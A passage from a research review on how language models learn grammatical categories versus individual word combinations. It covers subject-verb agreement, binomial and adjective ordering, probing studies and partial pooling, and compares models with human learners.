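Early in training, the loss on training and unseen sentences fell together in all three network sizes, towards the level expected from knowing the grammar alone. The smallest network stayed close to that level. In the larger two, the loss on training sentences later fell below it, while the loss on unseen sentences rose. In the largest, almost every sampled training sentence ended up more probable than the unseen ones. Memorising could lower the loss by at most one bit per sentence, because the training sentences are half of all the grammatical ones.

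Generalisation came before memorisation here, contrary to Morris and colleagues' proposal. But the unseen sentences are new only in how they combine all five words. Any two words from neighbouring categories, such as a particular A and a particular B, will have occurred side by side in thousands of training sentences. A table of neighbouring word pairs, with no categories, would therefore reach almost exactly 20.93 bits on the unseen sentences. The early phase rules out a learner that stores whole sentences, but not one that stores specific word pairs.

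In the other language, every word in category M comes before a word in N, every word in P comes before a word in Q, and about a fifth of the 5,000 possible pairs are missing from the training text. However, Wang and colleagues scored the total probability that a network gave to all 50 N words after an M word. A table of the word pairs seen in training could also pass this test, since each M word occurred with about 40 of the N words.

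Another result from the same networks is harder to explain by storage. Wang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the M words and of the P words, drew a line between the two averages, and gave the networks points along the line as if they were words. No real word lies at these points, so a table would have no entry for them. Early in training, the networks predicted N words for points near the M end and Q words for points near the P end, and the prediction changed smoothly in between. The largest network had this structure by step 300, within three passes through its training text, but later lost it. By the end of training, it gave N words a low probability even at the average of the M words, though it still made good predictions after the M words themselves.

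This is the clearest case of a model learning a category first and then replacing it with knowledge of individual words, but it may be weak evidence about ordinary language models. The 500,000 training steps amount to about 4,000 passes through the same 8,000 sentences, whereas a large model sees most of its text once or a few times. The artificial languages also combine their words evenly. In real text, a verb has some subjects far more often than others, and *Collocational bootstrapping* hypothesises that this unevenness affects whether a learner generalises to new pairs.

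### How agreement errors change

The best record for agreement itself comes from the October 2025 study *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*. It used the smaller Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. The researchers scored minimal pairs with and without a phrase between subject and verb at many checkpoints, and separated the results by combination of singular and plural nouns.

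The models went through three stages. At first, they favored whichever verb form was more common in the training text, as the verb-frequency baseline does. "Is" occurs about 2.06 billion times there and "are" about 0.82 billion times, and the models almost always chose "is". For other verbs, they favored the plural form. "Know", for example, is 12 times as common as "knows". Then, between about steps 128 and 512 for "is" and "are", the models began to match the verb to the noun just before it. After that, they improved on all sentence types.

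| Sentence | Always "is" | Match the nearest noun | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike [is/are] | Right | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bikes [is/are] | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The athletes near the bike [is/are] | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The athletes near the bikes [is/are] | Wrong | Right | Right |

Both heuristics score 50% on these four sentences, so a model could switch from one to the other without changing its average accuracy. The researchers therefore looked at each sentence type separately. Average accuracy hardly moved until steps 256 to 512, by which time accuracy on the individual types had already changed a lot.

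The three stages fit earlier findings that transformers first learn how common each word is, then which words follow which, and then longer sequences. Verbs whose singular form is split into two tokens, such as "admires", went through the same stages later. This makes sense if a model predicting the "-s" has to look back two tokens to find the noun.

The evidence does not settle whether classes or single words came first. A model in the middle stage might have learned that plural nouns go with "are", or it might have learned separately that "bikes are", "dogs are" and "keys are" are common. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it did not sort its items by whether the noun and verb had occurred together in training. Its authors call the work exploratory. It does show that models learn the whole rule, which requires finding the subject, after both heuristics.

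### Learning that the output does not show

Apart from the results for artificial points, all the dates so far are for changes in a model's predictions, and the model may have the knowledge earlier. A model's last step is to multiply its internal state by a matrix, called the readout, that gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the model has to learn this matrix too. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained probes on Pythia-6.9B, a larger model than those in the agreement study, to tell from its internal state whether a subject was singular or plural. The probes were almost perfect by step 512, when the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance.

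Each probe was tested on nouns it had not trained on, so the model was already marking number in a similar way across many nouns, which is some evidence for an early word class. A model that always chose "is" would also score 50% on a balanced test, so this model's 50% score fits the first stage of the agreement study.

He and colleagues then trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the models' predictions caught up with their internal states sooner, and the final prediction error was nearly the same. They trained each model once, on the task of predicting how common the next word would be. But the result means that estimates of when a model learns something, if based on its predictions, depend partly on a training setting that has little to do with what the finished model knows.

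This also affects the verb-class experiment, because that experiment measures divergences between predictions. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, the readout distinguished all 35 broad word categories that He and colleagues tested, such as nouns for animals. A readout that learned broad categories before the details of single words could make the predictions reflect word classes before single words, whatever the rest of the network had learned.

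The embeddings at the other end of the network show a similar pattern. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared the distances between word embeddings with several linguistic classifications in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. The match with parts of speech and verb classes peaked about 15% of the way through training and then settled at a lower level. They measured this match by rank correlation, which, like the Mann–Whitney test, can detect a class while the distances are still tiny. The early peak therefore does not prove that classes come before single words.

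Models do not learn all words at the same speed. Common words reached their final positions sooner, while rare words were still partly shaped by their random starting values. The words that moved most in the last 85% of training were rare, often technical ones, and they moved closer to their inflected forms. A model can therefore have a plural class early and still take much longer to place a particular rare noun in it, as the noisy symbolic learner would.

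## Statistical models that separate item preferences from class preferences

A trained model's choices can reflect both the general tendency of a class of words and the preference of a particular word or phrase. Researchers can separate these influences with regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several quantities contributes to an outcome. For each test item, they count how often each alternative occurs in a large collection of text and calculate which one the general tendency favours. The regression then predicts the model's choice from both. If the model has only memorised individual items, its choices should depend on the counts alone, whereas if it has also learned the general tendency, it should rely on that tendency more for rarer items, because its training data contain less evidence about them.

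This method suits binomials, which are phrases such as "bread and butter" that join two words with "and". Both orders are grammatical and mean the same. Subject-verb agreement is poorly suited to it, because the rule and a word's history nearly always predict the same verb form. English speakers strongly prefer "bread and butter" to "butter and bread", but hardly care about the order of "radio" and "television". Some binomial preferences follow general tendencies, such as putting the shorter word first or a male-coded word before a female-coded one, and others are specific to a phrase.

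### How people order word pairs

Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, tested people on 42 familiar word pairs and 42 they had almost certainly never seen, such as "bishops and seamstresses". For each pair, Morgan and Levy combined the known ordering tendencies into a single probability that the words would come in alphabetical order if only those tendencies mattered. For the familiar pairs, they also looked up how often each order occurs in a very large Google corpus.

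When participants chose the order that sounded more natural, the tendencies influenced their choices for both familiar and new pairs, but the counts were the stronger predictor for familiar pairs. In a second experiment, 400 people read the phrases one word at a time. The tendencies affected how fast they read new pairs, while only the counts had a detectable effect on familiar pairs.

Morgan and Levy explain the results in Bayesian terms. The tendencies give a person a prior expectation about a phrase, and each encounter with the phrase adds data that gradually outweighs that expectation. This experiment used only very common pairs and new ones, so it could not show a gradual change. In *Productive knowledge and item-specific knowledge trade off as a function of frequency*, Morgan and Levy (2024) tested pairs of varying frequency and found that knowledge of the particular phrase mattered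 less for rarer pairs. This knowledge still had some influence on pairs with a frequency below one in ten million.

### The same test on eight language models

Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, applied this design to eight language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3 with 70 billion. They used 594 pairs. After the words "Next item:", they compared the probability that a model gave to each order, and fitted this equation to each model's preferences:

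$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B \text{ and } A)} = \beta_0 + \beta_G G + \beta_O O + \beta_F F + \beta_{GF}\,GF + \beta_{OF}\,OF$$

$A$ is the word that comes first in the alphabet, which gives every pair a neutral reference order. $G$ is the general preference that the tendencies predict, and $O$ is the observed preference, based on the share of the pair's occurrences in Google's corpus that are in alphabetical order. Both are scaled to run from −0.5 (always $B$ first) to 0.5 (always $A$ first), so their coefficients are comparable. $F$ is the logarithm of the pair's total frequency, measured from the average. If a model relied more on general tendencies for rare pairs, $\beta_{GF}$ would be negative.

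| Model | $\beta_O$ (observed) | $\beta_G$ (general) | 95% interval for $\beta_G$ | $\beta_{OF}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.62 | −0.52 | −1.81 to 0.69 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 1B | 4.36 | 0.69 | −0.33 to 1.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.34 | −0.89 | −2.17 to 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.07 | 1.11 | −0.40 to 2.91 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 7B | 5.37 | −0.86 | −1.88 to 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.64 | 0.23 | −0.92 to 1.42 | 0.60 |
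| Llama-2 13B | 5.25 | 0.32 | −0.72 to 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3 70B | 5.00 | 0.10 | −0.63 to 0.85 | 0.65 |

In every model, the observed preference had a large effect and the general preference had no detectable effect. Since $\beta_{GF}$ was also indistinguishable from zero, there was no sign that the models relied on general tendencies for rare pairs such as "alibis and excuses". Houghton and colleagues conclude that the models rely on observed statistics in cases where people would use abstract knowledge.

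The data rule out a general preference more firmly for some models than for others. In Llama-3 70B, a pair of average frequency that always occurs in alphabetical order has an $O$ of 0.5, which favours that order by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12 to 1. Even at the top of the interval for $\beta_G$, the strongest possible general preference would favour an order by only 1.5 to 1. But for Llama-2 7B, the interval for $\beta_G$ reaches 2.91, almost as high as the estimate for the observed preference, so the result is compatible with a substantial general preference.

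Houghton and colleagues did find an effect of general preferences in a compressed copy of Llama-2 13B, but they excluded this result because the compression had damaged the model. The compressed model slightly preferred "error and trial" to "trial and error", and its description of a dream house repeated "a big, old house" over and over.

### Why seen pairs cannot settle it

Houghton and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish a model that never learned the general tendencies from one that learned them but doesn't use them for pairs it has seen. They also did not know how often each model had seen each pair. As with the rare words that White and Arase tested, a pair that a student has heard once may have occurred thousands of times in a large model's training text, so some of the difference between models and people may come from how much language they have seen, not how they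 learn.

The observed preference also partly reflects the general one, because the people who wrote the text have these tendencies. $\beta_G$ would differ from zero only if the tendencies pulled a model away from the proportions in the text. Training a model to predict text should discourage this for pairs the model has seen often.

Kapatsinski suggests another explanation, that the models may not represent some of the relevant properties, such as word length or social status. A model that receives "television" as a single unit gets no direct information about the word's length. The short-first preference that remained after datives were removed from the training text concerned the length of whole phrases, which a model can detect.

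Houghton and colleagues planned to test OLMo on pairs it had never seen, but they do not seem to have published that test yet. Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on adjective order in *Black Big Boxes*. English speakers find "large wooden box" more natural than "wooden large box", although context can reverse the preference. Jumelet and colleagues collected 9,396 phrases with two adjectives and tested the Pythia models on them.

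Memory for adjective pairs could explain most of the models' success. Picking whichever order of the two adjectives was more common in the training text got 86.8% of the phrases right, while the largest Pythia model got 88.1%, or 91.7% when also given the rest of the sentence. Only 39 of the adjective pairs never occurred in the full training text, too few for a separate test. Jumelet and colleagues therefore used checkpoints from the first tenth of training and checked which pairs had already appeared in each model's training data. On pairs not yet seen in either order, the models preferred the natural order up to about 85% of the time. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell later in training, probably because the pairs that remained unseen were harder.

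A model can learn a general word-order preference that would barely show up in a test on seen pairs. But this preference need not involve classes such as size and colour, because a learner that had stored how often each individual adjective comes first could also order many new pairs correctly.

### The direction and strength of a preference

In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison with text counts to eight languages. They translated 75 pairs of concepts, such as "men and women", and tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models usually preferred the order that was more common in web text, but they matched the strength of the preference less well. For example, a model might give a probability of 95% to an order that writers use 70% of the time. The match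 was worst in Arabic and closest in Chinese, where most pairs have a nearly fixed order, so a model can do well just by choosing the right one.

The study has no measure of general tendencies, so it cannot separate them from memory for particular pairs. However, the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B in one language also correlated with usage in other languages. Yang and colleagues think this suggests that the model combines evidence from that language with broader tendencies, although usage in the eight languages is itself correlated.

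They also trained a probe on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model to predict how fixed a pair's order is. On concepts outside its training set, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the text counts. Shifting the model's internal states along the probe's direction mainly changed how strongly the model preferred the order it already favoured. The model therefore seems to represent how fixed an order is in a similar way for different pairs.

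### Partial pooling

The regression equation treats item knowledge and general knowledge as two separate contributions. Statisticians often combine them by partial pooling, which estimates what happens in one context by mixing its own data with data from similar contexts. If $\bar{\alpha}_c$ is the average observed in context $c$ and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average for the whole group, the estimate is

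$$\hat{\alpha}_c = w_c\,\bar{\alpha}_c + (1-w_c)\,\bar{\alpha}, \qquad w_c = \frac{n_c/\sigma^2}{n_c/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of observations in the context, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single observations within a context, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between contexts. The weight on the context's own data, $w_c$, is larger when the context is frequent and when contexts in the group differ a lot.

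Suppose that writers put the shorter word first in 60% of binomials, with a $\sigma^2$ of 0.20 and a $\tau^2$ of 0.04. This means that the rate for a typical pair is about 20 points from the average. A learner has met one pair twice and another 200 times, always with the longer word first. These are the probabilities it should give to the shorter word coming first next time:

| | Rare pair (2 observations) | Common pair (200 observations) |
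|---|---|---|
| Pair's own data only | 0% | 0% |
| Group average only | 60% | 60% |
| Weight on the pair's own data | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Partial pooling | 43% | 1.5% |

The learner's estimate is still uncertain for the rare pair and almost certain for the common one. If pairs varied more, with both variances at 0.12, the weight on the rare pair's own data would rise to 0.67 and the estimate for that pair would fall to 20%.

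### GPT-2 and the group average

To test whether a transformer pools in this way, Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 on an artificial language of three-word strings. Each string consists of one of 110 new words, then X or Y, then A or B. Ten of the new words occur only before one of the two middle words, and the other 100 occur only before the other. X favours one ending and Y the other, but each first word also shifts the probability by a random amount. The frequencies of the first words follow Zipf's law. Each training set had 1,000 strings, and Kapatsinski fitted a hierarchical regression, the standard statistical method for partial pooling, to the same strings.

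After one pass through the data, or epoch, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all first words in each group alike. It then began to distinguish first words within a group, and by epoch 20 it relied mostly on what had followed each particular first word. For most of this time, it relied on the group more for rare first words than for common ones.

GPT-2's predictions came closest to the true probabilities at about epoch 11, which was also about when word frequency had its greatest effect on how much it pooled. Kapatsinski measured how much the group's probability and the context's own observed probability influenced the predictions at that point:

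| | GPT-2 at epoch 11 | Hierarchical regression |
|---|---|---|
| Group probability | 2.88 | 2.68 |
| Context's own probability | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Change in group influence with context frequency | −0.06 | −0.035 |
| Change in own influence with context frequency | 0.067 | 0.036 |

The signs match and the first two rows are close, but frequency had nearly twice as much effect in GPT-2 as in the regression. GPT-2 also fitted the true probabilities less well overall. But it pooled less when contexts within a group varied more, as the formula requires. Both GPT-2 and the regression pooled more when a group contained more distinct contexts, although the formula has no term for this.

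With further training, GPT-2 pooled less. By epoch 40 the effect of context frequency was no longer significant, though the group still had some influence at epoch 50. Kapatsinski suspects that large models, which are trained on even rare contexts many times, come to rely on those contexts more than people do.

The number 11 means little outside this experiment, because it depends on the size of the training set. The peak may also depend on the measure. When Kapatsinski measured the predictions in log odds instead of probabilities, the effect of frequency did not decline with training, although that analysis relies on arbitrary values for contexts in which only one ending had occurred. Pure memorisers can also master X and Y before the individual first words, as the dispute over verb classes showed, so this order does not by itself show that a learner acquires abstractions first.

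### How much weight at what frequency

Partial pooling offers a simple explanation for the binomial results. With the variances in the first example, the general tendency would have a weight of 0.05% for a pair seen 10,000 times. A learner that pooled perfectly would then look like a memoriser in the regression by Houghton and colleagues, yet prefer the natural order for a pair it had never seen. It is therefore more useful to ask how much weight the item and the class each have after zero, ten or a thousand encounters than to ask which of them a model knows. A test would have to choose pairs by their counts in the model's own training text.

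One result fits this explanation less well. In seven of the eight models, the observed preference clearly had less influence on rarer pairs, but the general preference did not have more. Under partial pooling, the general preference should gain the influence that the observed preference loses. Perhaps Google's counts reflect the model's training data less accurately for rare pairs, or the model falls back on a group average that the researchers' measure of general tendencies doesn't capture.

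Networks may not store the two kinds of knowledge separately either. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took words that occur in two classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and averaged a model's internal states for each word $i$ in each class $c$. They split these averages into parts:

$$M_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{i,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what "walk" has in common across its uses, $\beta_c$ is what all verbs have in common, and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. In the final layers of six models, all from the Pythia family or trained on a child-sized amount of text, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_c$ pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but $\gamma_{i,c}$ overlapped with both. With $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_c$ removed, a probe could still tell noun uses from verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy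 in the largest models.

Small networks trained on artificial languages sometimes developed this third part even when each word's behaviour followed entirely from the word and its class. A trace of a particular combination is therefore not evidence that the combination is irregular. The sizes of the parts also don't show how much each affects the model's predictions. The class part was usually the smallest for nouns and verbs, yet Pythia-1b passes most of the information about a subject's number through a single dimension.

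### Firm rules and soft preferences

The formula also predicts that the same learner will treat agreement and word order differently. Every singular subject takes the singular verb form, so $\tau^2$ is close to zero for that class, and the weight on a subject's own history should be too, however often the learner has met it. BERT behaved roughly this way, with almost the same accuracy on seen and unseen subject-verb pairs when Wei and colleagues controlled verb frequency. Binomials differ from each other, and Morgan and Levy's 2015 paper *Modeling idiosyncratic preferences* found that the more frequent ones have more fixed orders. A learner should therefore soon rely on its experience of a particular pair. A model that memorises word order does not necessarily memorise agreement, and success on unseen subject-verb pairs does not show that a model has general preferences about word order.

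BERT's errors on verbs like "combat" don't fit this prediction. Verbs almost never take their plural form after a singular subject, so a learner that pooled across verbs would give "combat" hardly any probability there, however common the form is elsewhere. BERT chose it in about 80% of such sentences. It may have pooled across the wrong group, such as all occurrences of "combat", instead of all verbs that follow singular subjects. The formula determines how much a learner should borrow from a group, but the learner, like an exemplar model, must already know which contexts are alike.
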